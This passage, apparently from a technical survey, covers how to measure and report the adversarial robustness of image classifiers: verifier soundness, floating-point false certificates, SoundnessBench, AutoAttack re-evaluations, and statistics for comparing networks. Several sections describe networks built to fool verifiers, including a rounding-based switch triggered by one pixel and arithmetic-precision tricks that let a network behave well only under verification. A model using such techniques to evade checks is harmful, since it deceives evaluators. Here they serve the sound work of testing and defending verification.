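3. Change small patches of that point at random by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and keep any change that lowers the margin.

Step 2 succeeded for 18 MNIST images and 26 CIFAR-10 images. The number that ended in a valid adversarial example depended on the program that ran the network:

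| How the program computes convolutions | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
| Standard method, ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
| Standard method, graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd method, graphics processor | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, so a certificate that holds when one program runs the network can be false when another program runs it.

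These rates are a poor guide to an ordinary test set, because Jia and Rinard darkened each image to bring it to the edge of robustness. Few unaltered images are that close. Suppose, as in the earlier distance calculation, that 3% of the images have their nearest error within each 0.01 interval of distance near ε. If rounding shifts the verifier's certified distance by 10⁻⁶, it affects about 0.03 images in a test set of 10,000. A shift a hundred times larger would affect about three images, or 0.03 percentage points of certified accuracy.

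Jin and colleagues found false certificates for unaltered test images. They moved each MNIST image towards misclassification in steps of 10⁻⁵ until its predicted class changed, measured the ℓ2 length of the total change, and tested whether a verifier would certify the original image at exactly that distance. Any such certificate would be false, because the misclassified image lies within that distance. A mixed-integer verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.83%, on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units. On a network trained to have only positive weights and biases in its hidden layer, it certified 60.76%. Beta-CROWN certified 2.6% on a network with a single hidden unit.

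This doesn't mean that 15.83% of the certificates in an ordinary evaluation are false, because Jin and colleagues chose a different distance for each image so that a known error lay right at the limit. They also used only the ordinary distance check for these networks, so some of the examples might fail the stricter one. An ordinary evaluation uses the same ε for every image, and few images will have their nearest error so close to it.

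Certifying a slightly smaller distance than the verifier computes removes most small errors, but no fixed allowance is always enough. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with inputs of 3.3 billion for which the rounding error in the certified distance reached about 1,000. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up at every step. In tests on random linear classifiers, this method cut their attack's success rate from as high as about 50% to zero. They did not test it on neural networks.

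Jia and Rinard suggest allowing for rounding error at every hidden unit, though this could make verification much harder. Another solution is to restrict weights and activations to coarsely spaced values, so that the program can round away its errors after each calculation. Binarized networks are an extreme case, so rounding error is much less of a concern for the exact results described earlier for those networks.

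### Networks built to get a false certificate

A developer who wants a false certificate can make rounding errors as large as necessary. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a small network with a unit that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a very large number. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. A solver may add the numbers in another order and get 0, which makes the network appear to return the same class for every input.

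Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 versions of this network, and the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues gave a false proof for every one with each of three solvers. The network's huge weights would be easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers. With ω = 2⁵⁴ and 20 layers, for example, the average weight needs to be only about 6.5. The disguised networks got false proofs in nearly every test.

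Zombori and colleagues then used the unit to add a switch to the small convolutional MNIST network, whose exact robust accuracy had been 95.62% at ε = 0.1. The switch turns on when the top-left pixel rises above 0.05, and it changes the network's answer to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so the network behaves normally on the unperturbed test set. But a perturbation can raise the pixel to 0.1 and turn on the switch for any image. The true robust accuracy is therefore 0%, yet the verifier still reported 95.62%.

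This switch would be easy to find without a verifier. It is on for half the values the pixel can take, so ten random points from a perturbation set would have a 99.9% chance of including an error. A developer could make the switch harder to find by requiring 20 such pixels to all be above 0.05, in which case only about one random point in a million would turn it on.

Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight by a tiny random amount and running the verifier again. The two large weights then no longer cancel. About half the time, the change disables the switch permanently. Otherwise the switch still works but no longer depends on rounding, so the verifier can detect it. When the changes were up to one part in a billion and the switch still worked, the verifier found the error for 98.3% of the test images. The same changes did not affect the original network's clean accuracy or its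 verification result for any image.

An evaluator can repeat this test several times, since the chance that five changes in a row all disable the switch is only about 3%. The developer can also deploy the altered network, so that the proof applies to the weights in use. But this defence was designed for one attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

Interval arithmetic with careful rounding doesn't fully solve the problem either. Slides by Continental (2026), the German car-parts maker, show this with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1. Adding the two ones first gives 2⁵³ + 2, which is exact, and the interval calculation returns that single value. Adding them to 2⁵³ one at a time gives 2⁵³, because each 1 is lost to rounding. The interval correctly bounds the mathematical sum but does not contain the result of the second order. A proof about the idealized network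 therefore may not hold for the deployed one, even if the verifier makes no arithmetic mistakes.

A network can use the same rounding effect to detect the machine it is running on. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, added from left to right, is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so a network could behave well when verified in 64-bit arithmetic and badly when deployed in 32-bit. Continental announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that are meant to cover every order of addition. Until such tools are in general use, an evaluator who doesn't trust a network's developer should assume that a certificate covers only the mathematical formula, and test the deployed program separately.

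### Testing a verifier on known errors

A bug in a verifier can produce false certificates even for ordinary networks. Evaluations usually run the verifier only on images that the attack failed to break, so its certificates can't contradict the attack's results and such bugs stay hidden.

An evaluator can easily test for false certificates by running the verifier, with its own attack turned off, on images that the attack broke, since any certificate for these images is false. If the verifier certifies none of the 250 such images in the earlier example of a thousand, its rate of false certificates on such images is probably below about 1.2%. However, the test is weakest where it matters most, because images that an attack breaks easily often have large regions of errors, and a slightly faulty bound may still be too low to certify them.

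A better test needs errors that exist but are hard to find. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to have such errors. Each input is a set of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers with a random label from two classes, and ε is 0.2 or 0.5. For ten inputs per network, Zhou and colleagues chose where to plant an error by moving every number up or down by at least 98% of ε, which puts the error near a corner of the perturbation set. With 25 numbers, the set has about 34 million corners.

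The training loss has two parts. The first raises the wrong class's score at the planted point until it is 0.01 above the correct class's score, then stops. Zhou and colleagues found that a larger lead made the planted errors easier for attacks to find. The second trains the network to correctly classify points that PGD finds, including those from the previous 300 rounds of training. When Zhou and colleagues trained four test networks on only the latest round's points, none of the planted errors stayed hidden.

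After training, Zhou and colleagues searched for the planted errors with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They kept the 206 of 260 inputs for which neither attack found an error. On two networks they examined more closely, the planted errors were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point. Even millions of gradient steps can therefore miss an error, although these networks were trained so that attacks would miss the planted ones.

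Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per input. Every proof in this table is false:

| Type of network | Planted errors | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no pooling | 137 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU, average pooling | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
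| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 | 0 | not supported | 19 | not supported |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting on activations. When the tools split the input region instead, they gave seven and four false proofs, respectively. Both tools compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which contained the bug. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when it didn't. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, although its developers suspect the way it works with the Gurobi solver.

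Many of the zeros in the table are weak evidence of soundness. Each network came with ten inputs that had no planted error, and a verifier that can't prove any of those is unlikely to give a false proof either. PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved none of them on the average-pooling networks, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none on the transformers. The first row is stronger evidence, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved between 17.5% and 85% of the inputs without planted errors across the different designs of ReLU network without pooling, and gave no false proofs for the 137 inputs with them. Most of the exact results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 described earlier come from networks of this general kind, though from other verifiers.

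SoundnessBench can also miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking ε and the range of every neuron, then tested them on four of the ReLU networks. No false proof appeared until they had shrunk these by at least 26%, or about 50% for one network. In another test, the tools could skip more than a third of the new subproblems at each split without giving a false proof. This is probably because these networks are hard to verify, so even a broken verifier often runs out of time before it reaches a false conclusion.

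*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of SoundnessBench in which every problem has a counterexample, so a reported proof probably indicates a bug. Comparing tools' results is a less reliable check. According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers in the 2023 competition, and no other tool could find a counterexample, but the organisers later found that the proofs were unsound. This is a reason to distrust ACT's proofs of all 200 transformer problems in 2026.

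Agreement between two verifiers is good evidence only if they don't share critical code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because both relied on the same library. Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues note that this method is tied to one verifier and can't test most others.

An evaluator can also compare a verifier's intermediate bounds with the values the network computes. Ladner and colleagues describe how ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that these values fall within the bounds. For example, if the verifier bounds a neuron between −1.1 and 0.9 but an input in the perturbation set gives 1.2, the bound is wrong. This check can reveal a bug even when the network classifies the sampled input correctly, so the evaluator doesn't need an adversarial example.

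## Networks too large to verify exactly

The classifiers with the highest accuracy under attack are far too large for a complete verifier, and their developers did not train them to be easy to verify. Attacks still give an upper bound on their robust accuracy, but verification may give no lower bound, or one close to zero. Trust in the upper bound then depends on indirect evidence, mainly the results when researchers attacked similar networks again.

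### The leading networks and their intervals

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10. This network has 94 layers and was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. For ImageNet, the table in the *RobustBench* software package has two large Swin-L vision transformers at the top.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
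| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, MIMIR training | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |

The ImageNet order had probably not changed by mid-2026, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same network sixth. The newest networks on both lists date from 2024, so more robust ones may exist elsewhere.

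Neither list gives a certified accuracy for any of these six networks, so the only lower bound on their robust accuracy is 0%, and the bounds for the CIFAR-10 leader are 73.71 points apart. Much lower down, RobustBench lists a five-layer network trained to be verifiable. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, but its robust accuracy lies between 32.24% and 32.64%, an interval of 0.4 points.

The leader is very probably the more robust of the two. The small network could be more robust only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for more than 41% of the test set, or about two thirds of the leader's vulnerable images. PGD missed that large a share on one of the small ReLU networks described earlier, but AutoAttack's search is much more thorough.

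For ImageNet, the best certified accuracy that De Palma and colleagues cited was 9.54%, at only ε = 1/255. Even if someone certified the same accuracy for the leading Swin-L at ε = 4/255, it would still be 50 points below the model's accuracy under attack. Randomized smoothing can handle large networks, but its certificates apply to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network.

Faster solvers alone are unlikely to close these intervals. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite thousandfold to millionfold speedups in mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s. If a verifier had to try every on/off pattern, each extra unstable ReLU would double the work, so a millionfold speedup would let it handle only 20 more in the same time. Branch and bound avoids most of the patterns, but a network the size of WideResNet-94-16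 computes millions of activations for each image.

### What happened when researchers attacked again

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from published papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than 10 points. Four published defences at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have between 0% and 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, although they classify 89% to 94% of clean images correctly.

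Other drops were modest. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* reported 57.4% robust accuracy for its CIFAR-10 network, and AutoAttack gives 54.92%. The outside evaluation mentioned earlier was only about 1.3 standard errors below AutoAttack's figure, so the two may well agree.

These re-evaluations measure the errors of the attacks that the original papers used. To see how far AutoAttack itself can be off, it is better to look at networks where a later attack lowered the accuracy further. RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy known from any attack. On CIFAR-10 the two differ for 16 of the 98 defended networks.

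For 11 of the 16, the developers had added one more targeted attack, MultiTargeted, which lowered accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. The table below shows the other five, along with a network from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list.

| Network | Original figure | Revised figure | Fall (points) | Vulnerable images AutoAttack missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 | at least 11% |
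| RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 | at least 13% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 2.53 | at least 8% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 | at least 24% |
| MixedNUTS, a combination of two networks | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 | at least 1.5% |
| DenseNet-121 with k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 | at least 15% |

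The last column is calculated from the published accuracies. For example, subtracting the neural ODE network's robust accuracies from its clean accuracy of 93.73% shows that AutoAttack broke 22.45% of the test images and the later attack broke 29.53%. AutoAttack therefore missed at least 7.08 of those 29.53 percentage points, or 24%. The true miss rates may be higher because the later attacks may also have missed some images.

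Developers add the MeanSparse operation to a trained network to flatten small variations of its internal features around their averages. A flattened feature has a gradient of zero, which hinders an attack in the same way as rounding the pixels. The revised figures come from APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation, the remedy for shattered gradients described earlier. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse had seemed to add 1.0 to 2.1 points to the robust accuracy of the three networks in the table. Under the adapted attack, all three scored 0.4 to 2.1 points lower than the same networks without MeanSparse.

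The neural ODE network is a modified version of another network on the list. The attack that lowered its accuracy to 64.20% combined AutoAttack with adversarial examples made on the unmodified network, whose gradients are easier to follow. FAB had broken no images on the k-winners-take-all network, but thirty restarts of Square Attack and one run of APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench also notes that an attack designed for this defence left a different network with 0.16% accuracy.

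A column in RobustBench marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. It marks the results for the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all networks but not those for the MeanSparse networks, so an unmarked result can still be off by two or three points.

High AutoAttack accuracies are especially suspect. On CIFAR-10, three of the five highest have since fallen by 2 to 7 points, while most of the lower ones have barely changed. A network can rank near the top because it is robust or because AutoAttack does unusually badly on it. Old figures also stay in use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the clean accuracy of robust and ordinary networks, still lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

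### Why a stable figure proves less than a fall

The measured robust accuracy of the first MeanSparse network fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when the new attack found adversarial examples for at least 218 images that AutoAttack had counted as robust. If those examples are valid, they prove that the old figure was too high.

If a second attack finds little or nothing new, either few vulnerable images are left or the second attack fails on the same images as the first. As an invented example of the second case, suppose 3,000 of 10,000 test images are vulnerable, and two attacks each break 99% of 2,000 easy images but only 1% of 1,000 hard ones. The first attack breaks 1,990 images. The second breaks about 30 more, which lowers the attack accuracy by only 0.3 points and leaves it almost 10 points too high.

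The first attack finds 66% of the vulnerable images, so its miss rate is 34%. If the evaluator estimated the miss rate from the overlap between the two attacks, the estimate would be far too low. The second attack, run on all the images, also breaks about 1,990, and the first attack had already broken 98.5% of those, which implies a miss rate of only 1.5%. The overlap gives the right answer only if the images that the second attack breaks are no easier for the first attack than the other vulnerable images, and this is rarely true of two attacks that follow the same gradients.

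Published agreement between attacks often has this weakness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that on its adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square Attack broke no images beyond those the two APGD attacks had already broken. The paper reasonably calls this consistent with an absence of gradient masking, but FAB also follows gradients, so its failure to break more images adds little evidence. Square Attack's failure is more informative about masking because it does not use gradients, but it is poor at finding the last few errors. In the BaB-Attack study described earlier, at least 88 of the 3,200 open images were vulnerable, and Square Attack broke only 7.

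An unchanged leaderboard figure is even weaker evidence, since it may only mean that nobody has published a stronger attack on that network.

### From small networks to large ones

Vidal and Ferry point out that heuristic methods can be judged against known optima or bounds, at least on smaller problems. For attacks, these are the networks small enough for a complete verifier, and the results on them are fairly encouraging. The pool of seven attacks that Marro and Lombardi tested came within a few percent of the exact distances on average. Its errors were also regular enough that a straight line relating the attack's distance to the exact one explained, on average, 99.2% of the variation on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.

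Larger networks provide some similar evidence. The 11 small corrections from MultiTargeted were all for networks with ordinary layers, and none exceeded 13 images in 10,000. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the leading network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image. These attacks mostly use the same gradients as AutoAttack, but they would probably have lowered accuracy further if AutoAttack were running too few steps or targeting the wrong classes.

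The networks that have been verified exactly are very different from the leading ones. Marro and Lombardi used networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, while the leading CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of millions. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 45% to 51% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leading network. Most of the exact results come from MNIST, an easy dataset. Marro and Lombardi say that their results may not hold for other data or other defended networks.

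The error could grow or shrink with network size. A larger network can compute a more complicated function, with more local maxima where an attack can get stuck. But it may also have more adversarial examples around each vulnerable image, so that an attack can reach one from more starting points. The networks with exact results span a factor of 40 in size, and we can't tell from them which effect is stronger in networks several thousand times larger than the largest of them.

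The exact results may also be too favourable, because they leave out the images that the solver could not finish. Training on PGD examples removes the errors that PGD finds, so the errors that remain may be harder than average for any similar attack to find. The larger distance errors after adversarial training, reported earlier, fit this explanation.

A calculation shows how much depends on the choice of precedent. If an attack broke a share b of the test images and missed a share r of the vulnerable ones, it overstated robust accuracy by

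b · r/(1 − r)

For the CIFAR-10 leader, b is 93.68% − 73.71% = 19.97%. Applying miss rates from other networks to it gives these hypothetical values:

| Miss rate | Where it occurred | Robust accuracy it would imply for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Strong attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST network, lowest possible value | 73.4% |
| 11% | PGD on an MNIST network at ε = 0.1 | 71.2% |
| 24% | AutoAttack on the neural ODE network, lowest possible value | 67.4% |
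| 43% | PGD on an MNIST network at ε = 0.4 | 58.6% |
| 67% | PGD on a PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 | 33.2% |

The last two rows are poor precedents because they come from a much weaker attack. The third row comes from a network with an added component that interfered with the gradients, and RobustBench mentions no such component in the leader. The most plausible guess is therefore that the leader's robust accuracy is overstated by a few points or less. It could be overstated by more, since the verifier in the BaB-Attack study could not rule out a miss rate of 31% on one small CIFAR-10 network, even after very strong attacks. The same miss rate would put the leader's robust accuracy at 64.7%.

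### Evidence an evaluator can still collect

One check that takes little extra work is to plot accuracy under attack against the amount of computation the attack uses. If accuracy is still falling steeply at the largest amount tried, the reported figure is too high. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used AutoAttack with 40 steps instead of 100 and without FAB, and got accuracies about half a point above RobustBench's, so the extra computation made little difference over that range.

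The curve should include different kinds of attack as well as longer runs. An example in the *RobustBench* package attacks a network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy is 58% under plain PGD, 54% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 52% after adding APGD with the DLR loss. These drops are only two images and then one, but the order of the attacks is a sensible one to follow.

A flat curve can't show that the search is complete, as the earlier example of easy and hard images showed. Longer runs would probably not have corrected the MeanSparse figures, because a flattened feature returns a zero gradient at every step. An evaluator should therefore look for parts of the network that block or distort gradients before running more restarts. RobustBench reduces this problem by generally accepting only networks with non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop, so the stability of its figures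 is a poor guide to defences that break those rules.

Another option is to certify at a smaller ε, since a verifier that proves nothing at 8/255 may prove a good deal at 1/255 or 2/255. Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 94%, an attack lowers it to 88% at ε = 2/255, and a verifier certifies 85%. The vulnerable images that the attack missed at that ε then make up at most 3% of the test set. Since the attack broke only 6%, it may have missed up to a third of the vulnerable images.

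These proofs give no lower bound at 8/255, because an image that is robust at 2/255 can have an adversarial example at 3/255. A low miss rate at the small ε also does not imply a low miss rate at the larger one. PGD's miss rate rose with ε on Jia and Rinard's large binarized MNIST network, for example.

An evaluator can also train a narrower, shallower network, small enough for a complete verifier to verify exactly, on the same data and with the same loss and ε. The evaluator then runs the same attack on the smaller network and compares the results with the verifier's, which gives the attack's exact miss rate on that network. Repeating this at several sizes shows whether the rate rises or falls as the network grows.

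The miss rate measured on the reduced network may not hold for the original, though, because small changes to a network can alter it a great deal. PGD's miss rate at ε = 0.3 was about three times as high on one small MNIST network as on another of the same design. The reduced network may also need simpler activation functions than the original to be verifiable. A trend measured between 20,000 and 80,000 parameters is also weak evidence for what happens at 200 million.

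The evaluator can instead keep the original network and shrink the perturbation set, for example by allowing only ten pixels of a CIFAR-10 image to change, which leaves 30 colour values free rather than 3,072. A complete verifier may be able to settle that problem even for a large network, as α,β-CROWN did for some one-pixel problems on VGG-16. Any adversarial example it finds also counts in the full perturbation set, and running the attack on the same ten pixels allows an exact comparison between the attack and the verifier. But a proof covers only changes to those ten pixels, and an attack that searches 30 values well may still do badly when all 3,072 can change.

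## Reporting and comparing robustness numbers

Papers use "robust accuracy" to mean an attack's upper bound, a verifier's lower bound, or an exact result. Readers can't tell which one a percentage is unless the paper gives the counts and settings behind it.

### What to report

A small MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues trained on PGD examples makes a good example, because their verifier ran out of time on some images. They tested it on all 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1 under the ℓ∞ norm, with pixels from 0 to 1. Each image ended in one of five groups:

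| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without perturbation | 96 |
| PGD found an adversarial example | 314 |
| Only the complete verifier found one | 11 |
| Certified | 9,279 |
| Undecided after 1,200 seconds | 300 |

A one-sentence report of these counts could read: "For ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, robust accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images is between 92.79% (certified) and 95.79% (no adversarial example found)."

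To check or repeat the result, a reader also needs:

- the norm, ε in raw pixel units, the valid input range, and whether the claim covers all real-valued images or only 8-bit ones
- the test inputs, listed by index, and how the evaluator chose them
- the count for every outcome, including clean errors, with a total that matches the number of inputs
- for each attack, the program and version, loss, target classes, steps, step size and restarts, and any changes made to suit the network
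- for the verifier, the version, solver, numerical precision, time limit per image and machine
- the network's weights, the adversarial examples and the outcome for each image

A time limit means little unless the report also identifies the machine, since a graphics processor may finish in seconds what takes an ordinary processor an hour. The 2026 verification competition is a good model. Ladner and colleagues name the three types of rented machine teams could choose from and give the exact versions of the software that checked counterexamples, such as ONNX Runtime 1.26.0. They also measured each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and subtracted it. A timeout, a crash and an answer of "unknown" all scored zero, and in a robustness report all three leave the image undecided.

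Releasing the weights saves other researchers a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues mention that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as evaluating them. The released weights should be the ones the evaluator tested, preferably with a one-line script that runs the whole defence on an input.

Carlini and colleagues also want papers to state a threat model, which sets out what the attacker is trying to achieve, what they know and what they can change. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Full reporting makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't strengthen a weak attack, and they warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist.

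### Common faults

The same MNIST network can produce several misleading figures:

| Faulty wording | What is wrong | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust accuracy is 95.90%." | This is accuracy under PGD, which missed at least 11 vulnerable images. | "Accuracy under PGD is 95.90%, an upper bound on robust accuracy." |
| "Robust accuracy is 96.83%." | This is the share of initially correct images that survived PGD, so it leaves out the clean errors. | "PGD broke 3.17% of the initially correct images. Accuracy under PGD is 95.90%." |
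| "Robust accuracy is only 92.79%." | This treats every undecided image as vulnerable. | "The verifier certified 92.79% of the images and left 3.00% undecided." |
| "Verification gives a robust accuracy of 95.79%." | This counts the 300 timeouts as robust. | "Robust accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%." |
| "Robust accuracy is 95.66%." | This drops the 300 timeouts and divides 9,279 by 9,700. | "Robust accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%." |
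| "The network is guaranteed to be robust." | This leaves out the norm, ε and the images. | "The verifier proved 9,279 of the 10,000 test images robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1." |

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks, and that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging a certification scheme. Reporting the norm, ε and the images used at least shows how narrow the guarantee is.

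A report of certified accuracy also needs to name the verifier. In the MNIST test by Maleki and Adibi described earlier, adding a second verifier raised the certified share from 22% to 36%. They plot both figures as "robust accuracy", so a reader who took the label literally would think the network had become more robust.

### Sampling error

The interval from 92.79% to 95.79% applies only to the 10,000 test images, not to new images of the same kind. If a share p of n randomly drawn images is robust, the 95% margin for new images is about

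1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

Near a robust accuracy of 63%, this gives:

| Test images | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.7 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| 10,000 | ±0.95 |

An evaluator who draws 1,000 images at random from a test set of 10,000, and makes a claim only about that test set, can use a slightly smaller margin of ±2.8 percentage points. The formula fails when the measured robust accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. For example, if all 200 images in a sample are robust, it gives a margin of zero. The 3/n rule from the audit of survivors works better in that case, and gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the share of new images that are vulnerable.

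Sampling error is separate from the gap between the bounds, so a report should give both. In the earlier example of a thousand images, the bounds were 62.3% and 63.8%. Subtracting the sampling margin of 3 percentage points from the lower bound and adding it to the upper one gives a range of 59.3% to 66.8% for new images.

Reporting the sampling margin separately from the gap between the bounds also shows which one to reduce first. For that network, settling the last 15 images would remove a gap of 1.5 points, while testing 10,000 images instead of 1,000 would cut the margin from ±3.0 to ±0.95 points. Testing more images would be the better use of computing time, provided the verifier can settle most of them. For the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench, the sampling margin is already below one point and the gap between the bounds is 73.71 points, so more images would hardly help.

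### Comparing networks on the same images

Some images are hard for almost any network. If two networks are tested on different samples, one may score higher just because its images were easier. Testing both on the same images removes most of this effect.

Suppose a verifier certifies 650 of 1,000 images for network A, and network B classifies 620 of 1,000 images correctly under attack. If the networks were tested on separate samples, the difference of 3.0 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of ±4.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

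Now suppose that the images are the same, and that 600 of them are in both groups. Then 50 images count only for A and 20 only for B. The margin for the difference depends mainly on these 70 images:

1.96 · √( 50 + 20 − (50 − 20)²/1,000 ) / 1,000 ≈ 1.6 points

A's lead of 3.0 points is now larger than the margin. This calculation requires the outcome for each image, not just the two totals of 650 and 620, which is a strong reason to publish per-image results.

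However, testing both networks on the same images doesn't narrow the gap between the attack and verifier results. An undecided image may be robust for one network and vulnerable for the other, so a cautious comparison must still allow for the worst case on both.

### When a ranking is justified

Network A is certainly more robust than network B on a given test set if

lower bound for A > upper bound for B

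The example above meets this condition, since A's certified accuracy of 65.0% is higher than B's attack accuracy of 62.0%. If the two intervals overlap, it is unknown which network has the higher robust accuracy. The comparison also requires the same norm and ε for both networks.

Tjeng and colleagues tested five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, which makes ten pairs. The rule settles nine of them, and in all nine the network with the higher accuracy under PGD is also the more robust one. The remaining pair is the PGD-trained network described above and another of the same design, trained against Wong and Kolter's bound:

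| | Trained on PGD examples | Trained against Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.96% | 1.89% |
| Error under PGD | 4.10% | 4.11% |
| Proven range for the true error | 4.21–7.21% | 4.38% |

PGD and certified accuracy rank the two networks differently, with the first ahead by one image under PGD and the second ahead by 2.83 points in certified accuracy. Neither ranking is justified, because the second network's robust error of 4.38% lies inside the first network's range. Dropping the timeouts would hide this uncertainty by giving the first network a robust accuracy of 95.66%, just above the second network's 95.62%.

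The first network is more robust than the second if fewer than 17 of its 300 undecided images are vulnerable, and less robust if more than 17 are. PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images on the second network. If it missed the same share on the first, about 27 of the 300 would be vulnerable, and the second network would be ahead by about ten images. That is only a guess, because PGD's miss rate varied a lot between networks in the exact comparisons.

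An evaluator doesn't have to resolve all 300 images to rank the two networks. Proving 284 of them robust would put the first network ahead, and finding adversarial examples for 18 would put the second ahead. A lead of ten images in 10,000 would still be too small to support a claim about new images.

Someone choosing between the two networks may not need the ranking at all. Carlini and colleagues point out that clean accuracy can matter more when attacks are unlikely. Suppose a share q of inputs comes from an attacker who always finds an adversarial example if there is one, and all errors cost the same. Even if all 300 undecided images are vulnerable, the first network makes fewer errors when

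0.96(1 − q) + 7.21q < 1.89(1 − q) + 4.38q

which holds for q below about 0.25. If less than a quarter of the inputs are attacks, the first network is the better choice on these figures. Above that share, the choice depends on the undecided images.

For large networks, the lower bound is usually zero or missing, so the rule justifies almost no rankings. A leaderboard can still rank these networks by attack accuracy if it labels the column "attack accuracy". That order is useful evidence of which networks are more robust when the same strong attack works about equally well on all of them, as the nine settled pairs suggest it often does. The order can also be wrong, as it was for two of the binarized CIFAR-10 networks described earlier.

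### What the standards require

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a published standard on formal methods and a draft standard on statistical ones. The published standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), lists three possible outcomes of a formal method: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. These correspond to certified, vulnerable and undecided inputs. Like Carlini and colleagues, the standard limits a local guarantee to the test sample it was proved on.

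The draft, 24029-3, is less careful about attacks. ISO/IEC (2025) suggest measuring adversarial robustness by the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. They name PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, for creating the perturbation. They do not mention that this rate is only a lower bound on the true error rate. Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM should never be the only attack in an evaluation, but an organisation could follow this part of the draft using only FGSM.

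The omission matters because the draft has organisations set a threshold in advance and count a system as robust if its measured failure rate is lower. With a threshold of 5%, the PGD-trained MNIST network would pass on its 4.10% error under PGD, although its true error could be as high as 7.21%. A safer rule would pass a network only if the clean errors, adversarial examples and undecided images together stay below the threshold, and fail it if the clean errors and adversarial examples alone exceed it. Results in between would need more work.

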